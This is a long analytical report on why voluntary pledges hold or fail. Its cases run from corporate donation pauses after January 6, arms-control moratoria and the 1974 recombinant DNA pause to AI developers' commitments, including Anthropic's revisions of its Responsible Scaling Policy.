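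Li's *Can Employees Shape Corporate Political Responsibility in an Era of Democratic Backsliding?* covers 803 listed companies from 2019 to 2022. In a typical quarter after the attack, about half of their PACs gave to an objector. A PAC was about 18 percentage points less likely to do so when the share of its company's employee donors who had supported Democrats was 23 points (one standard deviation) higher. Companies whose staff had supported Republicans who accepted the election result also held back more than those whose staff had supported objectors, so the pattern was not purely partisan.

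Employees' politics predicted which companies held back, even after Li accounted for the companies' pledges. The relationship was absent in the last quarter of 2020, before the attack, and was about as strong in 2022 as in 2021. It was no weaker for powerful objectors, including those on committees whose help the companies might need.

Li's explanation is that employees help fund the PAC and are better placed than customers to notice where the money goes. If they dislike its choices, they can stop contributing without anyone's permission. The evidence does not prove that staff applied this pressure, since executives may have acted on their own convictions. Their personal political donations also predicted what their companies did, and Li could not clearly separate their influence from that of other staff.

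### Other routes for the money

A company that had promised not to fund lawmakers who voted against certification could still give to the two Republican committees that help elect members of the House and Senate. General Electric said it would halt donations to these objectors, then gave $15,000 to each committee in April 2021. Pfizer had suspended donations to objectors for six months but gave the Senate committee $20,000 after three months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Big companies break donation pledge after Capitol insurrection*. A Pfizer spokeswoman said that giving to a group was different from giving to an individual lawmaker.

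CREW, a Washington watchdog group, calculated that corporate and industry PACs gave these committees $18.9 million in the two years after the attack, and gave $50.5 million directly to objectors. Companies had also funded the committees before 2021, so without figures from earlier years, the total doesn't show how much money they diverted because of their pledges.

Li and DiSalvo found that companies in the freeze group had not systematically used three other routes: PACs that politicians run to support their allies, donations by groups of employees, and gifts to an association of Republican attorneys general that had encouraged people to march on the Capitol. The finding is reassuring about the freezes, but it does not cover the party committees and cannot cover non-profit groups that campaign without naming their donors. Pfizer, Walmart and Home Depot were among the companies that did not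 disclose gifts to such groups, according to The Hill's *Few companies stick with pledge to shut off funding for GOP objectors*.

### Five years of defections

CREW tracked a wider set of companies and trade groups, including those that had promised only to "re-evaluate" their giving. The later figures come from its mid-2024 report, by which time it had identified a few more pledgers.

| Time since the attack | Pledgers | Had not resumed giving | Share |
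|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 231 | 101 | 44% |
| 2 years | 231 | 65 | 28% |
| About 3½ years | 249 | 37 | 15% |

More than half of the pledgers had therefore resumed within a year. The rate then fell to about 36% of those remaining in the second year, and to about 31% a year after that until mid-2024. The least committed companies probably resumed first, so those that remained were increasingly ones with little wish to resume, and the slowdown doesn't show that a promise grows stronger with age.

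CREW's two-year figure is strict because it counts a gift to a party committee as a resumption. CREW also acknowledges that some companies had promised only a temporary or limited halt. Using a different list, the newsletter Popular Information found 79 major companies still keeping their pledges after a year, according to CBS News' *Most, but not all, corporations kept their post-January 6 PAC pledges*. Corporate PAC money going to objectors had fallen by nearly two-thirds.

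Companies had more reason to resume giving after Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. By mid-2024 objectors chaired 12 House committees, and Mike Johnson, also an objector, was Speaker. One objector on the financial services committee had reportedly threatened to put companies that stopped giving on an "enemies list". Another 28 pledgers resumed between January 2023 and mid-2024, including Microsoft, Meta and Bank of America. Public attention had also faded by then, so it is hard to tell whether companies resumed because access had become more valuable or because they expected less criticism.

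*For Reputation's Sake* (Cohen, 2025) also tracked the largest companies into the 2024 election. It found a sharp but declining penalty for objectors over the two cycles, according to UC Davis' *PhD Candidate Alex Cohen publishes on campaign contributions to election deniers*.

By the fifth anniversary, Popular Information's *Five years later, these 10 corporations still aren't funding election deniers* (2026) identified ten companies that had kept their promise throughout. The list may be incomplete, because it includes at least one company that was missing from the previous year's list. Some of the ten gave up little by keeping their promise. Whirlpool closed its PAC in 2023, and Eversource, an electricity supplier, makes few political donations of any kind. General Mills kept its promise for four years, then gave $1,000 to an objector in March 2025.

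### How much did the wording matter?

The most obvious difference between the promises that lasted through 2021 and those that did not was how clearly the company had said what it would stop doing. Anyone with the list of 147 names could check whether a company had broken a promise not to fund them, but a company that had promised only to review its policy could donate to any of them without breaking its promise.

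| Company | What it promised in January 2021 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Nike | No support for members who voted against the election result | Gave to no objector in five years |
| AT&T | To suspend donations to members who objected | Gave to a PAC run by an objector in February 2021 |
| Cigna | No support for officials who "hindered a peaceful transition of power" | Gave to 15 objectors within a year |
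| Amazon | To suspend donations to objectors, discuss its concerns with them and weigh their answers | Resumed in September 2022 |
| Disney | No donations to objectors during 2021 | Resumed in July 2022 |

Cigna's wording seemed at the time to cover the objectors. The company later argued that votes in Congress are "by definition, part of the peaceful transition of power", and that its pledge therefore applied only to people who had incited violence or tried to obstruct the transfer in other ways. Nike's pledge mentioned the vote, so Nike could not make the same argument.

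Pledges that named the objectors could still be open-ended. AT&T and Amazon said they had "suspended" donations without saying for how long, as did most other companies. Amazon said in 2022 that its policy was "not intended to be permanent", according to Popular Information's *10 corporations that kept their promises after January 6, 2021*. Disney set an end date and kept to it, but it resumed donating in time to help objectors in the next election, so its pledge did those objectors little harm.

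At the end of 2021 Popular Information asked 183 companies about their plans, and only seven explicitly promised to withhold PAC money from objectors in 2022. Three of the seven, Airbnb, Eversource and Lyft, were among the ten still withholding it in January 2026. Microsoft, another of the seven, kept its promise for 2022 and later resumed donating to objectors. Seven companies are too few to prove much, and those willing to repeat a promise after a year were probably already the most committed.

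Governments also mostly kept the trade pledge on tariffs, the part that was easiest to define and measure, while helping their industries in ways that could be argued not to count as "barriers". But WTO law also limited tariffs more tightly than subsidies, so the pledge's wording may explain little of this difference.

For the donation pledges, employees' politics could probably explain only part of the difference. Companies that froze donations to objectors had a higher share of Democratic donors on their staff than companies that paused all giving, by 12 points. On Li's estimate, that would make them about 9 points less likely to fund an objector in any quarter. The actual gap in 2021 was probably much larger, because nearly all the companies that froze donations to objectors gave nothing for most of the year, while about half of the PACs in Li's sample gave in a typical quarter. This comparison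 is rough because the two studies cover different companies and the groups differed in other ways besides employees' politics.

The wording may not explain the rest of the gap either. Managers who expected to resume within months had good reason to announce a review, while those who meant to hold out could name the people they would not fund without expecting to go back on it.

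## Which conditions separate the pledges that hold from those that fail?

The donation pledges alone cannot show whether precise wording helps companies keep their promises or whether companies that intend to keep a promise word it more precisely. Researchers who pool many treaties or voluntary programmes can at least check which features usually go with success.

### What pooled studies of treaties found

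For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They pooled 82 of these, which supplied 199 estimates. The studies covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, also reports a comparison of four design features. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

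The researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic so that they could compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. If a treaty cut some harm by 2 points and the standard error was 1 point, the Z-statistic would be 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would roughly halve, and the same cut would score 4. The pooled figures are therefore a better guide to whether treaties had an effect than to how large it was.

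The finding on oversight seems to conflict with the soy moratorium, which worked best where someone could trace a cleared field to a farm. But soy traders acted on what the monitors found, and many treaties don't require anyone to do that. Violations can also be detectable without an oversight clause, as nuclear tests in the atmosphere were.

Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the later legal obligation does. Fading public attention could also explain this.

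### What pooled studies of voluntary programmes found

Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled the available evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants had improved no more than other companies. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), a much larger analysis covering 103 studies of 23 programmes, found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules and checks did more to improve members' environmental and financial performance. The two results are compatible if most programmes are lax, and *Calling All Volunteers*, a review of industry self-regulation, concludes that most lack the monitoring and enforcement that would discourage free riding.

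Even the favourable estimates are modest. A comparison of case studies in Resources (2007), the magazine of an American research institute, found effects of zero to 28%, and of zero to 10% for energy-related programmes. The only programme unrelated to energy was 33/50, so the 28% must belong to it, and later researchers doubted that it had any such effect. *Motivating without Mandates* finds mostly small effects, and that the most successful programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation.

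A newer study of 33/50 supports the point about pressure. Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna analysed 8,670 plants, according to Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*. On average, participants polluted about as much as non-participants. Major polluters in the programme cut their emissions relative to those outside it, but smaller polluters did not, and some increased theirs. Zhang and Khanna think this was because the public was watching the large polluters, though they may also have had more cheap cuts available.

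Outside environmental policy, the evidence is thinner. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports the views of well-placed people in four rich countries on the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after the code was adopted, most said it had not significantly changed policy, much as they had after eleven months.

### Why the pooled results may mislead

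Hardly any of these schemes assigned members at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The bias could also run the other way if governments insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting. For voluntary programmes, *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that poor data and self-selection have led people to overstate what the programmes achieve.

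Failures are also harder to study, because pledgers stop talking about them. Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies with targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these targets, 88 failed and 320 disappeared, so the failure rate is between 8%, if all the targets that disappeared were met, and 39%, if none were. Companies had received better news coverage and higher environmental scores when they announced their targets. But the news media covered only three of the 88 known failures, and investors did not visibly react to the failures.

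The newest review, *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* (Becker, McGivern and colleagues, 2026), examined 36 sets of voluntary guidance on reaching net zero emissions and found gaps in accountability. These gaps give little reason to think that the next round of climate targets will be easier to judge. The review did not measure whether companies that followed the guidance cut their emissions.

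### Six conditions and the historical cases

The pooled studies and the earlier cases suggest six conditions that might help an unenforced pledge to hold:

- The pledge names a narrow act, so a breach is hard to argue away.
- Outsiders can see a breach soon after it happens.
- Giving up the act costs little, or there is an acceptable substitute.
- The pledger's main rivals have made the same promise.
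- Somebody can answer a breach by retaliating or by taking their business elsewhere.
- A firmer rule takes over before public attention fades.

In the table, a cross marks a mismatch, where the condition was present but the pledge failed, or the condition was absent but the pledge held. The nuclear operators and clothing brands faced penalties for breaking their pledges, so these don't count as unenforced, but they help to test the last two conditions. Two cases had mixed results and get no crosses. All the ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way.

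| Pledge | Named act | Visible | Cheap | Rivals bound | Someone can hit back | Firmer rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, 1928–39 | partly | yes ✗ | no | yes ✗ | partly | no | Failed |
| Gas between European powers, 1939–45 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no ✗ | Held |
| Gas against Ethiopia and China | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no | partly | no | no | Failed |
| Biological weapons (Soviet Union) | yes ✗ | no | no | yes ✗ | no | no | Failed |
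| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no | Failed |
| Nuclear tests above ground, from 1963 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no ✗ | Held |
| Anti-satellite missile tests, from 2022 | yes | yes | yes | no ✗ | partly | no ✗ | Held so far |
| Chemical companies' pollution | no | yes ✗ | no | partly | no | partly | Failed |
| Nuclear operators' safety | no ✗ | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | Held |
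| Clothing brands in Bangladesh | yes | yes | no ✗ | partly | yes | yes | Mostly held |
| Amazon soy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no ✗ | Held until 2026 |
| G20 trade barriers | partly | yes | no | yes | partly | no | Mixed |
| Donations to election objectors | some | yes | partly | no | partly | no | Mixed |

A small sacrifice and the ability to retaliate best distinguish the pledges that hold from those that fail. Each points to the wrong outcome in one of the eleven cases with a clear result, compared with four cases for each of the other four conditions.

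It seems that a pledge usually holds only if it names a narrow act and a breach would be visible, but that these conditions are not enough. Nearly every pledge that held met both. So did the gas pledge that Italy broke, when Ethiopia could describe the breach exactly but do almost nothing about it.

Of these conditions, having the main rivals bound by a pledge is the least reliable sign that it will hold. The 1928 pact failed even though almost every important government had joined. The anti-satellite pledge has survived without Russia or China, probably because the United States has little wish to repeat such tests. The soy traders kept their pledge for nearly twenty years without a firmer rule, until state tax laws made it more expensive.

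The score for how much a government would lose by keeping its pledge is partly circular, because breaking the pledge can raise the score. The clearest sign that the Soviet government valued biological weapons highly is that it secretly built them after promising not to. A fair test would score this loss using only evidence from before the outcome was known. That is possible for a few cases, such as nuclear testing, where governments knew in 1963 that they could continue underground.

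Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only 13 cases, so no statistical method could separate the conditions' effects. Another case can at least show how the conditions work together.

### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first used plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, that would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in this way.

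Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) warned in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that a dangerous gene might spread, because researchers usually grew recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and the signatories wrote that they were judging a potential rather than a demonstrated risk. They also acknowledged that the delay would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

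The pledge still allowed scientists to do plenty of research. They could join other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, although the letter urged them to weigh such experiments carefully. The pledge also covered the field's leading researchers. Its signatories included Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose work the letter cited as examples of what had become possible.

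The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". This is hard to prove because nobody inspected laboratories, but the need to publish discouraged violations. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that scientists work for the credit of discovering something first, and must publish a full account to claim it. A biologist who broke the moratorium could therefore gain little without revealing the violation. However, someone could have done the work in secret and published after the pause ended.

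At least one laboratory changed its plans. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wrote to the signatories that he would stop plasmid experiments he was already doing. But some of the restraint came before the pledge. Berg had postponed a tumour-virus experiment in 1971 after a colleague warned him about it.

The letter had also proposed an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The moratorium was then seven months old and under strain. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed.

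On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor would set the rules for their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted that work should resume with safeguards, and then approved the organisers' provisional statement with only four or five hands raised against it. Watson and Cohen were among those opposed. Cohen said he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

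*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched types of experiment to four levels of containment. At the "moderate risk" level, for example, researchers had to wear gloves when handling infectious material, keep the laboratory's air pressure low so that air flowed in, and use bacteria and plasmids that multiplied poorly outside the laboratory. Much of the postponed work could go ahead with the specified containment. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, including the copying of DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

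The day after the conference, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. It paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could punish a breach by withholding money. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, writes that the restrictions were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. By then researchers had found the dangers much smaller than they had feared.

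The moratorium met all six conditions at least partly, so its success fits the pattern. But it was an easy case, because a small group of people who knew one another had to wait seven months, with no disaster to deal with and a date for reconsidering already planned. A biologist who expected the pause to end so soon had little to gain from breaking it, and we can infer little from its success about how long the same people would have waited.

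### Do the conditions cause success?

The best evidence that some conditions help pledges hold comes from comparisons where little else changed. Italy, Britain and Germany had all promised not to use gas. Italy used it against Ethiopia, which could hardly retaliate, while Britain and Germany held back from using it against each other. The soy moratorium had no detectable effect where nobody could monitor fields or identify farms. Laboratory experiments allow tighter comparisons because the experimenters decide which groups can talk or fine one another, and groups that could do both did better than those that could do only one.

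Independent checking may also have an effect of its own. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* studied thousands of American factories and ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires certification by an outside auditor. The standard attracted factories that were already cleaner, the opposite of the adverse selection in Responsible Care, and adopting it led them to improve further. But when the chemical industry later introduced outside auditors, researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents. Audits are probably more effective as a condition of joining than as a later requirement for existing members.

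The donation pledges suggest that wording is the condition with the strongest case for being only a sign that a pledge will hold, rather than a cause. Governments, too, choose narrow renunciations because those leave them free to do what they value. Adding a list of names to a half-hearted donation pledge might make the company refuse to sign, but that could still be useful, since outsiders would at least learn something from the refusal.

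Adding penalties also carries a risk. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, notes some evidence from private contracts that outside coercion can crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping an agreement. But stricter schemes did better on the whole in the pooled results on treaties and environmental programmes, which suggests that this is not the usual outcome.

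Pledges that require little sacrifice probably hold partly because the sacrifice is small and partly because some pledgers never wanted what they gave up. People can also reduce the sacrifice deliberately. The 1963 treaty let weapons laboratories test underground, and the scientists at Asilomar promoted weakened bacteria that made the postponed experiments safer. In both cases, an acceptable alternative helped replace a temporary pause with restrictions that lasted longer, although the Cuban missile crisis had also made governments keener on an agreement by 1963.

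### Does a weak pledge delay law or prepare it?

The theory that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation has some experimental support. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes run by companies. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Signing up all the main rivals is supposed to help a pledge hold, but it also makes the pledge better at heading off a law. However, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, and a bill can pass or fail for many other reasons.

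A pledge could also lead others to decide that a technology needs a law, because it shows that the people who know the technology best are afraid of it. This seems to have happened with recombinant DNA. Fredrickson describes five years of hearings, lawsuits and draft bills after Asilomar, as public fear spread.

Some of the scientists who had asked for restraint then fought the legislation. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that New York's governor vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists such as Norton Zinder. Zinder had signed the 1974 letter. In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a national commission for biology like the ones that regulated atomic energy. The bill died in a House committee, partly because two of the committee's leading members disliked each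 other, so its failure can't be credited to or blamed on the scientists' self-restraint alone.

Time's *Doomsday* reports that in February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance allowing the research to resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. The National Library of Medicine overlooks this ordinance when it writes that none of the federal, state or local proposals became law. In Cambridge, the scientists' rules had given the council a text to adapt.

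NIH's rules bound laboratories that took federal money but not private companies doing similar work, a gap that a federal statute might have closed. The dangers turned out to be small, so the gap apparently did little harm. NIH could also relax its guidelines more easily than Congress could have amended a law. If the early fears had been right, both the gap and this flexibility would have looked much worse.

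The weapons pledges also had mixed results. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped lead to the 1972 convention, but it had no inspectors, and members who later wanted to add them needed the consent of governments that had reason to object. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed, but within two years the three governments that had observed it agreed to a treaty banning some of the same tests.

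Whether a pledge leads to a firmer rule seems to depend on whether someone with power over the pledgers is ready to impose one. The signatories of the 1974 letter had asked NIH to set up a committee and draft guidelines, and that committee was about to hold its first meeting when the scientists voted at Asilomar. By contrast, the G20 leaders asked the WTO only for reports, and most companies that paused their donations in 2021 promised only to conduct their own reviews.

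## What became of the pledges AI developers made before 2026?

In June 2020 Amazon and Microsoft promised to keep facial recognition software from American police while they waited for lawmakers to regulate it, and IBM left the facial recognition business the same week. These decisions were the closest AI developers came before 2026 to a renunciation after a catastrophe. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons followed a protest by its staff, and Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models was not a response to a disaster. Most of the industry's other promises were conduct pledges.

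### Facial recognition after the killing of George Floyd

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest, and protests against police brutality spread across the United States. Facial recognition played no part in his death. According to Dastin (2021), civil liberties groups had been fighting Amazon for years over police use of its facial recognition software because false matches could lead to unjust arrests. The protests made their case much harder to ignore.

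IBM (2020) told members of Congress on 8 June that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reported that the company also opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reported that IBM would still support existing clients. The pledge covered only "general purpose" software, so it also did not rule out software built for a single customer. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government system that would match faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise.

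Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition software, Rekognition. The statement quoted in CE Pro's *Amazon Extends Ban on Sharing Face Recognition with Police* (2021) exempted organisations like Thorn, which works against child trafficking. Amazon hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass safeguards, according to Courthouse News. Congress passed none during that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" without giving a reason.

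Microsoft said it would hold off selling facial recognition software to police until regulations were in place (AI Business, 2021). The pledge was shallow, since the company was not selling the software to American police departments at the time, according to its president, Brad Smith.

Amazon's moratorium lasted beyond its original term, unlike many of the donation pauses of 2021. Its effect on policing is harder to judge, because no public register shows which police forces use which software. Police could also still buy from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC, which had made no such pledge.

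### Google's promise on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

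The promise seems to be one reason Google withdrew that October from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. In December 2022 it accepted a share of the replacement contract. This did not plainly break the promise, because cloud computing is not a weapon and outsiders cannot see what an army runs on Google's servers.

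On 4 February 2025, Google deleted the list. Its new principles allow work whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military use a year earlier, and President Trump had returned to office two weeks before. Google's promise had lasted more than six and a half years, but the staff who pressed the company into making it in 2018 no longer had enough power to defend it. In April 2024, Google had fired dozens of employees who protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

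### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ranked models by "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each level. Level 3, for example, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without help. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. A later company statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

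The policy set out how Anthropic would know when to stop. Anthropic would measure a model's progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power its training would have needed if methods had not improved. It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore quadruple its effective compute before the next and still be below the expected danger level.

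The stated exception was a narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. A footnote ruled out the most obvious excuse, that other companies' models were also dangerous. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the emergency clause mattered less than the board's power to amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees.

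| Version | In force from | Main changes affecting the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Unilateral commitment to pause; tests at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Commitment kept; tests every six months; fixed sixfold buffer dropped |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
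| 3.0 | February 2026 | Unilateral commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the definition of a "highly capable" model, on which the remaining commitments to delay depend |

Anthropic made the first revision after reviewing its own compliance. It reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area it had not properly established the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It then relaxed the rules on the three-month interval and the buffer, arguing that the interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the buffer with confidence. Those are reasonable grounds, but the revision also meant that the same lapses would no longer count as breaches.

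In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The company withdrew that commitment nine months later.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had done little about AI safety. The higher safety levels might also require defences that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state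 hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The July version still commits Anthropic to delaying its work in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case it promises to match their precautions.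 "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that AI was dramatically speeding up AI development.

In terms of the earlier example of two rival companies, the 2023 pledge amounted to giving up the dangerous practice whatever the rival did, and a company that does this earns nothing if the rival carries on. The 2026 version is closer to giving it up only if the rival does too. That kind of strategy can sustain restraint in a repeated game, so the 2026 version isn't necessarily weaker in practice. But each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

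### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. His account fits the later versions better than the first. The 2024 text had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 text had only the emergency clause, and its footnote on rivals had the opposite implication.

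The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance. But he argues that people had relied on the promises, and that withdrawing them made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI argues that, on balance, it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

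In November 2026, Anthropic held back on new models without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in starting to train the next model. By that account, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution, not prompted by any incident or substantiated concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down.

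The delay makes it harder to measure what the old pledge achieved. If Anthropic's leaders are willing to hold back a model without having committed to do so, some of their earlier caution probably had little to do with the pledge.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. These included promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges concerned the companies' conduct, and no company gave anything up.

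Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched public documents for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

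The study counted a developer's silence as failure, so the 17% average for securing model weights is hard to interpret. The scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information.

Some scores are too high. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate either met the requirement automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company got the point for describing what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

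The scores are also weak evidence of the effect of signing, because there is no comparison with companies that did not sign or with the signatories' earlier behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The earlier group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The elections accord

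In February 2024 technology companies meeting in Munich agreed on eight steps against deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as labelling it and detecting it on their platforms. Twenty-seven companies eventually signed. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggests that the accord's vague, non-binding wording helped to attract so many different companies.

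*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined what the accord's signatories reported afterwards. When a senator wrote to ask about their progress, 85% provided some information, but only 12 of the 27 replied when the institute asked in December 2024. Across the three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66% of the eight commitments, even though one of these was to be transparent. The institute took their claims at face value because the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them.

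Some replies were substantial. Google described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X said its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

AI did not visibly decide any major election that year. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) gives some of the credit to AI companies, along with public policy. The Brennan Center also found no direct evidence that AI changed a result, but thinks the threat was real and growing. The companies' work may have helped, but the fears may also have been exaggerated. Without a comparison, the calm outcome does not show how much the accord achieved.

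### Danger thresholds after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. This was mostly a conduct pledge, but it included a conditional renunciation in which each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

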